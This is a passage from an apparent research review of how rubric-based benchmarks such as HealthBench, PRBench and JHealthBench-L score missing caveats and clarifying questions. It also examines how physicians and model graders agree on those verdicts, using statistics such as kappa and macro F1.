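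Physicians can write a criterion that rewards giving information in a particular order. Ravichandran and colleagues reprint part of a rubric about a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, who keeps bleeding into a joint while his blood pressure drops. The rubric gives 10 points if the first one or two sentences of the reply tell the clinician to call for help. The other positive criteria they show give 7 points for fluids and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. A reply that opened with a few questions, however relevant, and then covered everything else would get 15 of these 25 points, or 0.60.

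When a message's urgency is unclear, *ClinAlign* requires the model to both ask targeted questions and list the warning signs that mean the user needs urgent care. With chest pain, for example, the model might ask when the pain began and tell the user to call an ambulance if it spreads to the arm or comes with breathlessness. The user then has safe instructions even if the conversation ends there.

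*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores the handling of missing information separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. Before grading, the rubric's users decide which missing facts are essential and which would merely help. A model that fails to ask for an essential fact adequately and at the right time can score no more than 2, unless it does something else that the answer key accepts as a substitute, which could include giving a conditional answer. The scale does not apply when the task leaves no room for seeking or identifying missing information. These rules avoid penalizing a model for not asking when it could not ask, but they require someone to decide in advance which alternatives are safe.

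Models rarely replied with only a question in JHealthBench-L. Hisada and colleagues found that replies of fewer than 60 characters, which include clarifying questions, one-word answers and refusals, made up 6% to 7% of the replies from the LLM-jp 4.1 models, a family of Japanese models. The 8-billion-parameter version typically wrote about 1,060 characters per reply, compared with 4,434 for its predecessor in reasoning mode. It met 24.6 percentage points fewer of the completeness criteria and 8.8 points fewer of the context awareness criteria. The shorter replies lost most on completeness, as the worked example would suggest, but they did not gain on context awareness, where brevity helps only if the model asks something useful.

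### Uncertainty in law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones, written by 182 professionals, with 19,356 criteria in total. Its rubrics include a "Handling Uncertainty" category for incomplete or ambiguous information, which a reply can address by stating its assumptions, asking clarifying questions or presenting alternative scenarios. PRBench puts clarifying questions and conditional answers in the same category, whereas HealthBench puts questions on one axis and hedges about evidence on another.

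Warnings have their own category, called "Risk & Regulatory Disclosure" in finance and "Risk & Ethical Disclosure" in law. The finance category covers the financial and compliance risks of a request or a proposed method. The legal category covers limitations, necessary disclaimers and the limits on practising law without a licence. HealthBench has no separate axis for warnings.

The definition of "Handling Uncertainty" fits missing facts better than unsettled law, and hedges about the likely outcome of a case can be scored under other categories. One sample question concerns a man in New Hampshire whom police charged with wiretapping after he filmed an officer. The rubric gives 8 points for saying the charge will "likely" be dismissed, but counts them under the category for applying the law to the facts. The uncertainty score thus misses some hedging, much as HealthBench's context awareness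 score does.

The weights have the same range as in HealthBench, but the expert must pick one of six levels of importance before choosing a number. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points are essential to an adequate answer, those worth 4 to 7 improve it but are not strictly required, and those worth 1 to 3 are optional extras. The other three levels match these but apply to faults.

A sample finance question gives points for acknowledging uncertainty. It asks how a bank could keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, and a reply gets 7 points for stating at least five of seven listed assumptions, such as the size of the bank's credit lines and the currencies it needs. On this scale, 7 points means the expert considered the assumptions important but not essential. The 17 criteria printed for this question total 124 points, so a reply that states none of the assumptions but meets every other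 criterion still scores 0.94, and only the categories show the omission.

Akyürek and colleagues also tell rubric writers not to penalise the same mistake twice by repeating a criterion, and say that their criteria always check for the presence of something good or bad. That rules out the mirrored pairs found in some HealthBench rubrics. But their own scale lists "errors or omissions" among the faults that deserve -4 to -7, which doesn't fully fit with checking only for presence.

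PRBench uses a different formula for category scores because a rubric may have only negative criteria in a given category, and HealthBench's formula would then divide by zero. PRBench subtracts the lowest possible total from the points earned, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. Suppose a category has one criterion worth +7 for stating an assumption and one worth -5 for presenting a guess as fact. A reply that does neither scores 0/7 = 0 under HealthBench's formula but (0 + 5)/(7 + 5) = 0.42 under PRBench's. Because a reply that disclosed nothing can score 0.42 in a PRBench category, that score is not comparable to the 0.379 for context awareness in JHealthBench-L.

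Among the six leading models of late 2025, GPT-5 scored highest on handling uncertainty in both fields, while Grok 4 Fast Reasoning led by a wide margin on legal risk disclosure. Newer models have replaced both. The researchers encouraged the experts to state the relevant jurisdiction in their questions, which made the rubrics less subjective. This also limits what the uncertainty scores measure, because jurisdiction is one of the first things a lawyer would need to ask a client about.

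## Do experts agree that a caveat is missing?

A physician's verdict on an omission is a useful standard only if other physicians would usually agree. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this using the physician judgments that accompany HealthBench. For these, 186 physicians read replies and marked the consensus criteria as met or not met. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

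Across the study's seven groups of cases, physicians disagreed most often about context seeking (30.0%), which concerns whether a reply handled missing information properly. Emergency referrals had the next highest rate of disagreement (25.8%), and hedging had the lowest (19.2%).

These rates apply only to general criteria, such as whether an emergency referral appears early and clearly. Physicians might agree more often on a specific criterion like "mentions the interaction with warfarin", which leaves less to interpret. The physicians also didn't have to decide whether a criterion belonged in the rubric. For example, two physicians may agree that the ibuprofen answer doesn't mention kidney disease, while only one of them thinks it should.

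### How good is 77.5% agreement?

Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. They marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time. Two graders who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the graders' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If every case had exactly two graders, the HealthBench figures would give a kappa of about (0.775 - 0.646)/(1 - 0.646) = 0.36.

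Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is far more common than the others. When physicians reviewed the adapted Japanese criteria for Hisada and colleagues, they agreed 93.7% of the time, but the chance-corrected score (kappa) was close to zero. Nearly every rating was "no issue", so they could have agreed almost as often by chance.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers were correct, and their mean kappa was 0.612, compared with the 0.36 above. They agreed on 80.1% to 89.1% of answers, depending on which model had written them. Correctness may be easier to agree on than whether a reply meets a general standard, although the two studies also used different questions and answers.

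Two physicians rated harm from omissions for *IatroBench* on its scale from 0 to 4. They gave the same score to 69 of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.326, and were within one point of each other on 98. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.578. Since most scores were 0 or 1, they probably often disagreed about whether an omission mattered at all. One of the physicians had written the scenarios and the model answers, and so began with more knowledge of them than the other.

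### Where the variation comes from

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that some physicians are simply stricter than others. To test such explanations, Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model that divides the variation in verdicts among three sources:

| Source | Share of variation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others, whatever the criterion |
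| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

Differences in physicians' general strictness account for little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians can also be strict about particular things. A physician who has treated a serious bleed might always insist on an explicit warning about blood thinners but be relaxed about everything else. When the researchers added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of the variation, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion. These habits therefore seem to matter more than general strictness.

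The remainder includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the individual case, although they interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments. If 50 of 100 replies met the single criterion "mentions the interaction with warfarin", and every physician marked all 100 correctly, the remainder would be 100% even though no physicians disagreed. The physician's share would be 0% because all physicians gave the same verdicts, and the criterion's share would be 0% because there is only one criterion.

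The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% is disagreement. With two graders per case, the variation within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variation is 0.18, so about 62% of it is disagreement between physicians who graded the same case, and the other 38% is differences between cases. The criterion accounts for at most 15.8 of those 38 points, so at least 22 points come from replies that differed in ways physicians agreed on.

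Disagreement is still the largest part, and Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed it more directly by modelling whether physicians split on a case instead of which verdict they gave. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of that variation, depending on the method. Knowing which criterion physicians were applying helps to predict whether a reply will pass, but is little help in predicting whether they will agree.

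Other features predicted disagreement poorly too. No two medical specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria that required value judgements, but this explained about 1% of the variation. A model that combined several simple features, including reply length and criterion wording, scored 0.58 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

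### Missing information and unsettled medicine

The clearest pattern appeared when the researchers compared cases by the uncertainty tags on their conversations:

| Tag | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 compared with no uncertainty. For irreducible uncertainty the factor was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so the study found no effect, though a modest one is possible.

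The average disagreement rate across all these cases is 19.2%, exactly the rate for hedging, so the tagged cases are probably the hedging cases. If so, the low rate for hedging is an average of two kinds of case. Physicians mostly agree on how a reply should hedge about unsettled evidence, but agree much less when the doubt comes from something the user didn't say.

Physicians also disagreed more often when the user had given too little context. Among 3,230 cases tagged for context, they disagreed on 35.3% of those with too little and 25.8% of those with enough. Even the lower rate is above the overall rate of 22.5%, so having enough context doesn't guarantee agreement.

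Physicians agree about whether a caveat is missing when the medicine is unsettled, but disagree when the patient's details are missing. One plausible reason is that each physician fills in those details differently. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about ibuprofen without mentioning that he takes warfarin, and it gives the usual dose and adds "check with a pharmacist if you take other medicines". A physician who pictures a healthy 40-year-old may find that sufficient. Another, who pictures a 75-year-old on six drugs, may want the chatbot to ask before giving a dose. Nothing in the conversation shows which of them is right. If the man asks about glucosamine instead, both physicians know that trials have had conflicting results, and both look for a sentence saying so.

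Physicians may also differ over whether a question, a conditional answer or a general warning is enough. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, reprint a consensus criterion for conversations where the model should not seek more context. A reply fails if it asks follow-up questions or states what further information would help. A physician applying this criterion to "tell your pharmacist which medicines you take" must decide whether that is a request for context or ordinary advice.

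The tags may also have reduced disagreement about unsettled medicine. Physicians had to agree on them, so questions where they dispute whether the evidence is settled, such as whether a treatment is proven, probably didn't get the irreducible tag. The 13.4% therefore shows that physicians grade fairly consistently once they agree that the evidence is unsettled, though they may still disagree about which evidence is unsettled.

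There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations. The comparison also doesn't adjust for which criteria physicians applied under each tag. If the criteria for conversations with missing information were harder to judge, that could account for part of the gap.

ClinConsensus offers some evidence that physicians disagree about what is sufficient. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians grade the same replies, and each group gave 82,500 verdicts. Cases with low agreement often involved replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, the limits on a medicine or the plan for follow-up. For example, if a reply tells a patient to "see a doctor if it gets worse", one grader may count that as a warning, while another may mark the warning as missing because the reply names no symptoms.

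### Why a doubled risk explains only 3%

Reducible uncertainty doubles the rate of disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. These results are compatible because physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with reducible uncertainty, so agreement is the better prediction for any single case, whatever its tag.

The tags are also too coarse to predict much. Each tag applies to a whole conversation, but each conversation contributed about 12 cases, which differed in the reply, the criterion or both. The missing information may matter a great deal for a criterion such as "asks about other medicines" and not at all for one about clear language. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians instead mark the combinations of reply and criterion where missing information affects the verdict.

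The problem can be large enough to be worth fixing even when the figure for explained variation is low. If the disagreement rate under reducible uncertainty fell from 28.0% to the 13% seen under the other two tags, physicians would disagree on about 500 fewer of the 8,526 tagged cases, removing roughly 30% of the disagreements in this part of the data.

The researchers propose closing such gaps by writing more complete scenarios. This would work for many criteria, but it would ruin a test of whether the chatbot seeks context. If the man's message says he takes warfarin, the chatbot has no reason to ask. For such tests, it would be better to leave the message as it is and tell the graders what counts as adequate, for instance that a conditional warning is as good as a question.

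### Is the limit on agreement structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that much of the disagreement is structural and that better rubrics alone won't remove it. Their main evidence is that the features they tried don't predict the disagreement. But a crude feature like word count could easily fail to capture a cause that a physician would spot on reading the case. The study also compared only 34 criteria, all of them general, so it can't show how much specific criteria would help.

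There is little other evidence on better rubrics. Han and Kim had a language model reword five consensus criteria that model graders had applied inconsistently, and found no improvement in the graders' agreement with physicians. But the physicians had used the original wording, so the experiment can't show whether clearer criteria would help physicians agree with one another.

Agreement was higher in ClinConsensus, by Zheng and colleagues, than in HealthBench. The usual measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where 1 is a perfect match. Physicians reached 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, while the two groups in ClinConsensus reached 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the replies. The difference may be partly because ClinConsensus uses criteria specific to each case. It may also be because the Chinese physicians marked only about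 half of the criteria as met, and a high macro F1 is easier to reach with an even split than when one verdict is rare. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that HealthBench's level of agreement is the best physicians can do.

A more basic obstacle is that 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders. When two physicians disagree, the result is a tie, and nobody can tell whether one of them holds an unusual view or the whole profession is divided. Two very different situations would both produce disagreement on 22.5% of cases. In one, 13% of physicians would dissent from the majority on every case. In the other, physicians are evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Five graders per case would help to tell them apart:

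| Result with five graders | 13% dissent on every case | Even division on 45% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 50% | 58% |
| Four against one | 37% | 14% |
| Three against two | 13% | 28% |

If most splits were four to one, a majority vote would be a fairly reliable way to decide whether a caveat is missing. If many were three to two, the result would depend heavily on which physicians were on the panel, and a benchmark would do better to report the split than to treat the majority's answer as correct.

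The dataset doesn't show whether each physician's own view is stable, because no physician graded the same case twice, and adding more graders would not fix this. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies of such variation and distinguishes lasting habits from passing influences. A doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer might develop a lasting habit of sending every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan. The same doctor might dismiss another patient's chest pain as a muscle strain because the clinic is running late that day.

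Physicians may disagree because of passing influences or because of lasting differences in how they judge replies, and only having them grade the same cases again can separate the two. If they reversed their own verdicts on about 22% of cases, passing influences alone could account for all the disagreement. If they reversed only 5%, most of it would come from lasting differences, which training or clearer criteria might reduce.

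Research on other medical decisions suggests that reversals are common. In a study by Rutkow and colleagues that the review covers, surgeons judged the same written cases at different times, and at least 20% of their answers changed in 12 of the 19 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that passing influences could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on pathologists who repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding in breast biopsies, only 53% of the time. But pathologists are especially inconsistent about atypia, so the estimate may be too high for simpler questions, such as whether a reply mentions a drug interaction.

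To explain why two physicians disagree, either they would have to compare their reasons or a third physician would have to review the case, a process known as adjudication. More graders or repeat grading would not explain it. When they disagree about whether a caveat is missing, one of them may have overlooked a sentence near the end of a long reply, and will change the verdict once a colleague points it out. If they pictured different patients, a note on who the reply is for could resolve the disagreement. If both have read the same sentence with the same patient in mind and still disagree about whether it is a sufficient warning, the criterion needs to state a standard, or the benchmark has to accept two answers.

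Without adjudication, researchers have to deal with ties another way. Han and Kim left them out, which is the main reason their comparison with physicians covers only 654 of 799 cases. Excluding ties makes the remaining verdicts more dependable but removes the cases where physicians disagreed about whether a reply had done enough. *LiveMedBench* averages two physicians' scores for each reply. If one accepts "check that it suits your other medicines" as the warfarin warning and gives 1.00, while the other gives 0.60, the average of 0.80 matches neither opinion.

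Adjudication can also produce agreement for the wrong reasons, for example when a junior doctor gives way to a senior one. Physicians should record their verdicts and reasons before discussing them. Researchers could then count how many disagreements ended because someone found an overlooked sentence and how many ended because someone gave in.

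## Do model graders agree with experts?

Researchers check a model grader's verdicts by asking physicians to mark some of the same replies and counting how often the model agrees with them. Published results range from about 0.67 to 94.6%. Much of that spread comes from the studies rather than the graders, because the studies use different statistics, different mixes of verdicts and different ways of settling disputes between physicians.

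### Raw agreement, kappa and macro F1

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which the grader and the physician give the same verdict. A poor grader can score high on this measure when one verdict is much more common than the other. Physicians answered "met" in 77% of their HealthBench judgments, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but never detect a missing caveat.

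Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, gives this grader 0. Macro F1 exposes it too, because it averages separate F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* gives the formula for each verdict:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

For "not met", TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician mark as not met. FP is the number that only the grader marks that way, and FN is the number that only the physician does.

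Suppose physicians mark 77 of 100 criteria as met. A grader that marks every criterion as met has an F1 of (2 × 77) ÷ (2 × 77 + 23) = 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.435. The table compares it with a hypothetical grader that reads the replies but also makes 23 mistakes. It marks 8 of the 23 unmet criteria as met and 15 of the 77 met criteria as not met.

| | Always says "met" | Reads the replies |
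|---|---|---|
| "Met" verdicts matched | 77 of 77 | 62 of 77 |
| "Not met" verdicts matched | 0 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |
| Macro F1 | 0.435 | 0.705 |

A grader that randomly marked 77% of criteria as "met" would have a macro F1 of 0.50, so the baseline for comparing scores is 0.50 rather than 0. When the grader and physician mark "met" equally often, kappa equals 2 × macro F1 − 1, which helps in comparing studies that report only one of the two.

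Macro F1 is also symmetric, as *LiveMedBench* notes. Its value is the same whether the physician or the grader is treated as correct, so it can show that they disagree but not which of them is right.

### GPT-4.1 and the physicians in 2025

When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, it checked its original grader, GPT-4.1, against the 60,896 physician judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the grader's macro F1 was 0.709 (a kappa of about 0.42), while physicians reached 0.57 to 0.73 with one another, depending on the theme. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training medical models with reusable criteria, reports that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician in five of the seven themes, ranked in the top half of physicians in six, and was never in the bottom third.

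This comparison is fairly even because it scores both GPT-4.1 and the physicians on their agreement with other physicians. But the average physician's score is a low standard. In the theme where physicians agreed least, it was 0.57, not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. A grader can also outrank most physicians without knowing more medicine by giving the most common verdict, since each physician's score drops whenever they hold an unusual view.

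Disagreement among physicians can explain only part of GPT-4.1's 0.709 score, although Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the score to that disagreement rather than to a weakness of the model. Disagreement does limit how well any grader can score, because a grader can match only one of two physicians who disagree. But if every case had exactly two physicians, a grader that matched all their unanimous verdicts would score between about 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it marked the cases where they split. GPT-4.1 must therefore have contradicted physicians on some cases where they agreed with each other.

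The check also covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies criteria written for a single case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that OpenAI had refined its criteria for its grader. This refinement may have helped GPT-4.1.

### The grader test in JHealthBench-L

JHealthBench-L is a more recent test with case-specific criteria. Hisada and colleagues built it because a translated rubric can contain criteria that don't fit the users' country. In one conversation about chest pain, a criterion worth 9 points required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 replies written for users in Japan met it. After the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 replies met the criterion.

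GPT-5.5 first translated the conversations and criteria, then searched the web and proposed a version suited to Japan, with sources. For each criterion, a specialist physician kept the plain translation, accepted the proposal, wrote their own version or deleted the criterion. Specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria and wrote their own version for only 4.4%. The finished benchmark has 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria.

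Two other physicians then reviewed each case and, in the same session, marked whether an existing reply from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both had seen with the same wording (kappa 0.51, macro F1 0.756). A group centred on the study's physician co-authors decided the label wherever the two disagreed or a criterion's wording had changed. This produced 997 adjudicated labels for 77 cases, after the team dropped two cases in which the reply belonged to a different version of the conversation.

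Hisada's team tested nine grader configurations, built from five models, against these labels. The table shows each model's best configuration. "Average error" is the average distance between the grader's score for a case and the adjudicated score, and "bias" is the average signed difference.

| Grader | Macro F1 | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 0.144 | -0.046 |
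| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 | -0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default reasoning | 0.847 | 0.197 | -0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 0.226 | -0.192 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 | -0.219 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 0.235 | – |

The first three configurations are too close to rank. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model the researchers could run on their own machines, did slightly worse when it reasoned step by step first (0.820 versus 0.825). All nine configurations were stricter than the adjudicated labels, and GPT-6.1-Sol, the least accurate, scored cases 0.22 too low on average. Even the best grader was typically off by 0.14 on a single case, so a benchmark average is much more reliable than the score for any one reply.

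Comparing the macro F1 of 0.851 on the Japanese labels with GPT-4.1's 0.709 would exaggerate any progress since 2025. The two tests used different criteria and had different mixes of verdicts (48% of the Japanese labels are "met"). The mix matters because a grader that judged 85% of the met criteria and 85% of the unmet ones correctly would have a macro F1 of about 0.85 with an even mix, but 0.81 if 77% were met. The Japanese labels are also adjudicated, while GPT-4.1 was scored against individual physicians, who often disagreed with each other.

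### Does 0.851 beat a physician?

All nine configurations scored above 0.756, the two physicians' agreement with each other. This doesn't show that the configurations judged replies better than a physician, because the 0.756 reflects mistakes by both physicians, while the 0.851 reflects the mistakes of only one grader.

Judged by how often they agree with each other, two careful physicians can look worse than a model that is less accurate than either of them. In the study, one physician had a macro F1 of 0.858 against the adjudicated labels and the other 0.898, both higher than the best grader. Because the verdicts were evenly mixed, macro F1 is close to raw agreement, so the physicians differed from the adjudicated labels on roughly 14.2% and 10.2% of criteria. They rarely both differed from the labels on the same criterion, since the group mostly stepped in only where the two disagreed.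 Adding the two shares gives 24.4% disagreement, or 75.6% agreement, which is the figure the study found.

But the 0.858 and 0.898 overstate how well the physicians judged, because the adjudicated labels came from their own verdicts. If both physicians overlooked the same warning at the end of a reply, it would be labeled missing, and a grader that found it would be marked wrong. The physicians had also just reviewed the criteria they were applying. The Japanese test therefore can't show whether graders or physicians judge better.

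Hisada and colleagues also ran a check in English that compares graders and physicians more evenly, using 52 conversations for which OpenAI had published 852 physician judgments. Graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against one another, the reverse of the order in the Japanese result. The sample is small and covers general criteria, so it doesn't establish that physicians are better, but it shows how much the result depends on the reference.

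*An evidence-traceable benchmark* avoids both problems. Three senior physicians independently mark the same 159 answers. The study compares each physician's verdict with the one the other two share, and a fourth physician decides where those two disagree, so no one is measured against a standard that includes their own verdict. But the benchmark's rule for accepting a grader is lenient. A grader passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the reviewers' scores, so it can pass while agreeing with the reference less well than the average reviewer does.

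### Agreement above 90%, and a jury of models

Ismail and colleagues report much higher agreement for their five difficult scenarios. Three model graders matched the clinicians' verdicts on 92.8%, 93.7% and 94.6% of 552 labels. These percentages are not corrected for chance, but they are well above chance level. The clinicians marked 211 of the 552 as met, so a grader that always marked "not met" would agree 62% of the time. If the graders marked "met" about as often as the clinicians did, their kappas would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89.

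Part of the explanation may be that each criterion makes a single, specific assertion taken from an ideal answer. Another possible reason is that whenever at least two of the three graders disagreed with the clinician, the researchers sent the criterion back to the clinician, whose second verdict was final. This is a sensible way to catch the clinician's mistakes. But if the percentages are based on the final labels, it also raises agreement, because the clinician reconsiders only verdicts that most graders reject, so mistakes they share are not reviewed.

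A few reversals would noticeably raise measured agreement. If all three graders initially disagreed with the clinicians on 28 of the 552 labels, and the clinicians then reversed all 28, each grader's agreement would rise by five percentage points, for example from 89% to 94%. To separate this effect from the graders' accuracy, a study would have to report agreement before and after reconciliation, or also have the clinicians recheck a random sample of undisputed labels. Ismail's team treats the graders as a check on the clinicians rather than a replacement for them.

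MedHELM, a collection of 121 medical tasks, provides another result that seems to favour models. Its jury, a panel of language models, rated answers on a scale. MedHELM measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls towards 0 as their differences grow relative to the differences between answers. Ismail and colleagues report a correlation of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

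Borgohain and Mariathas think the jury was probably more consistent than the clinicians, not better at judging. Pooling several ratings cancels some of the random variation in each, which a single clinician's rating can't benefit from. Pooling ratings from several clinicians might help just as much. The difference is only 0.04, and both figures are low.

### Grading the same reply again

A model grader can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Hisada's team graded the same replies twice on 183 criteria whose wording and weight had not changed, and 7.3% of the verdicts flipped. This regrading noise arises because language models usually generate text partly at random.

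The flips largely cancel out over a whole benchmark. Three runs of the main grader on the 997 labels gave macro F1 scores of 0.852, 0.848 and 0.845. They matter more for a single reply, where about one of the 13 verdicts changes each time the grader runs. If the verdict on the warfarin warning changes, the same ibuprofen answer can go from 0.60 to 1.00 on the four-part rubric. Running the grader several times is therefore a more reliable way to check whether a particular reply lacks a caveat.

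Replacing the grader changes more verdicts than running it again. Hisada's second grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with the first on 86.0% of verdicts, so they differed about twice as often as the first grader differed from itself. What this does to benchmark scores varies:

- Yang and colleagues regraded GPT-5's replies with o3 instead of GPT-4.1. None of the ten scores they report, two for each axis, changed by more than 0.012. Both graders come from OpenAI, which may be one reason they agreed so closely.
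- *MedPsy* (2026), which presents small medical models, used three graders from different developers. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest scores, Llama-3.3-70B came next and GPT-OSS-120B gave the lowest, but the released models kept the same order.
- On a HealthBench sample, Rao and Callison-Burch found that three inexpensive models matched the majority verdict of the physicians on 70.4% (GPT-5.6 Luna), 76.4% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 79.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of criteria.

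So two graders can rank models the same way even when their scores aren't comparable. But agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing an explanation, on nine sets of human judgments from several fields. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. If graders tend to overlook the same missing warning, adding a second or third grader gives little protection.

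### How many missing caveats does a grader catch?

The overall figures don't show what share of omissions a grader catches. In the first example, a grader with a macro F1 of 0.705 caught 15 of 23 failures. A more lenient grader that caught 10 of the 23 and wrongly failed 5 of the 77 met criteria would have a macro F1 of 0.708 and a raw agreement of 82%. Both scores would be slightly higher than the first grader's, even though the lenient grader would miss more than half of the omissions.

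Real graders differ in this way. To choose a grader for evaluating an offline medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, Ren (2026, *MAM-AI*) compared five candidates on 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had labeled. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed, 85.2% of which they labeled "met". The macro F1 scores are calculated from Ren's percentages.

| Grader | Overall agreement | "Met" verdicts matched | "Not met" verdicts matched | Macro F1 |
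|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement with physicians, but it passed more than half of the criteria they had marked as not met. GPT-5 recognised 81.9% of these failures, more than any other model, but ranks last on both overall agreement and macro F1. Both measures penalise false alarms, and about two-thirds of GPT-5's "not met" verdicts contradicted the physicians.

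The better choice of grader depends on whether anyone reviews its verdicts. If a physician reviews every reply that GPT-5 marks as failing, its false alarms take up time but few real failures are missed. Without that review, the false alarms would make models look much worse than they are. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians' and partly because anyone can run it again.

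The "not met" column includes failures other than missing caveats. HealthBench's general criteria also cover matters such as relevance, so a reply can fail one of them for asking an unnecessary question. To measure how well a grader detects omitted warnings, researchers would have to select the criteria that require a warning, have physicians identify the replies without one, and report the share of those replies that the grader marks "not met".

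## How do graders credit an absent caveat or overlook one that is there?

Graders over-credit an answer when they mark a required caveat as present even though it is absent or too vague. They under-credit an answer when they mark the caveat as missing even though the answer contains it, often in words they weren't looking for.

Suppose the man with the sore knee takes iron tablets as well as warfarin. The rubric has the criterion "tells the user that black stools need urgent care", because black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. The answer ends with "see a doctor if you're worried". Iron also turns stools black, so the man may think his tablets are the cause and not worry. A grader that accepts that closing advice as the required warning gives the answer too much credit.

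Compound criteria lead to the same mistake. If the criterion is "mentions the interaction with warfarin and suggests an alternative", an answer that recommends paracetamol because it is gentler on the stomach meets only the second half, but the grader may still pass the whole criterion.

A grader under-credits an answer if, for example, the answer says that ibuprofen "can cause dangerous bleeding in people on blood thinners like yours", but the grader marks the warning as missing because it doesn't find the words "interaction" or "warfarin". On the four-part rubric used earlier, overlooking the warfarin warning or crediting it when it is absent shifts the score by 0.40.

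### Errors in research and coding tasks

The most detailed study of both errors comes from outside medicine. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test built from 1,615 cases of web research and 843 of coding. Each case pairs one criterion with either a model's research report or the full record of a model editing files and running tools. The reports average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the coding records 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers resolved the rest by going back to the evidence.

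Eighteen models then graded the same cases. Their score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria they marked as met and the share of unmet criteria they marked as unmet. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
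| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The human figures are somewhat flattering, since the final labels came from the labellers' own verdicts.

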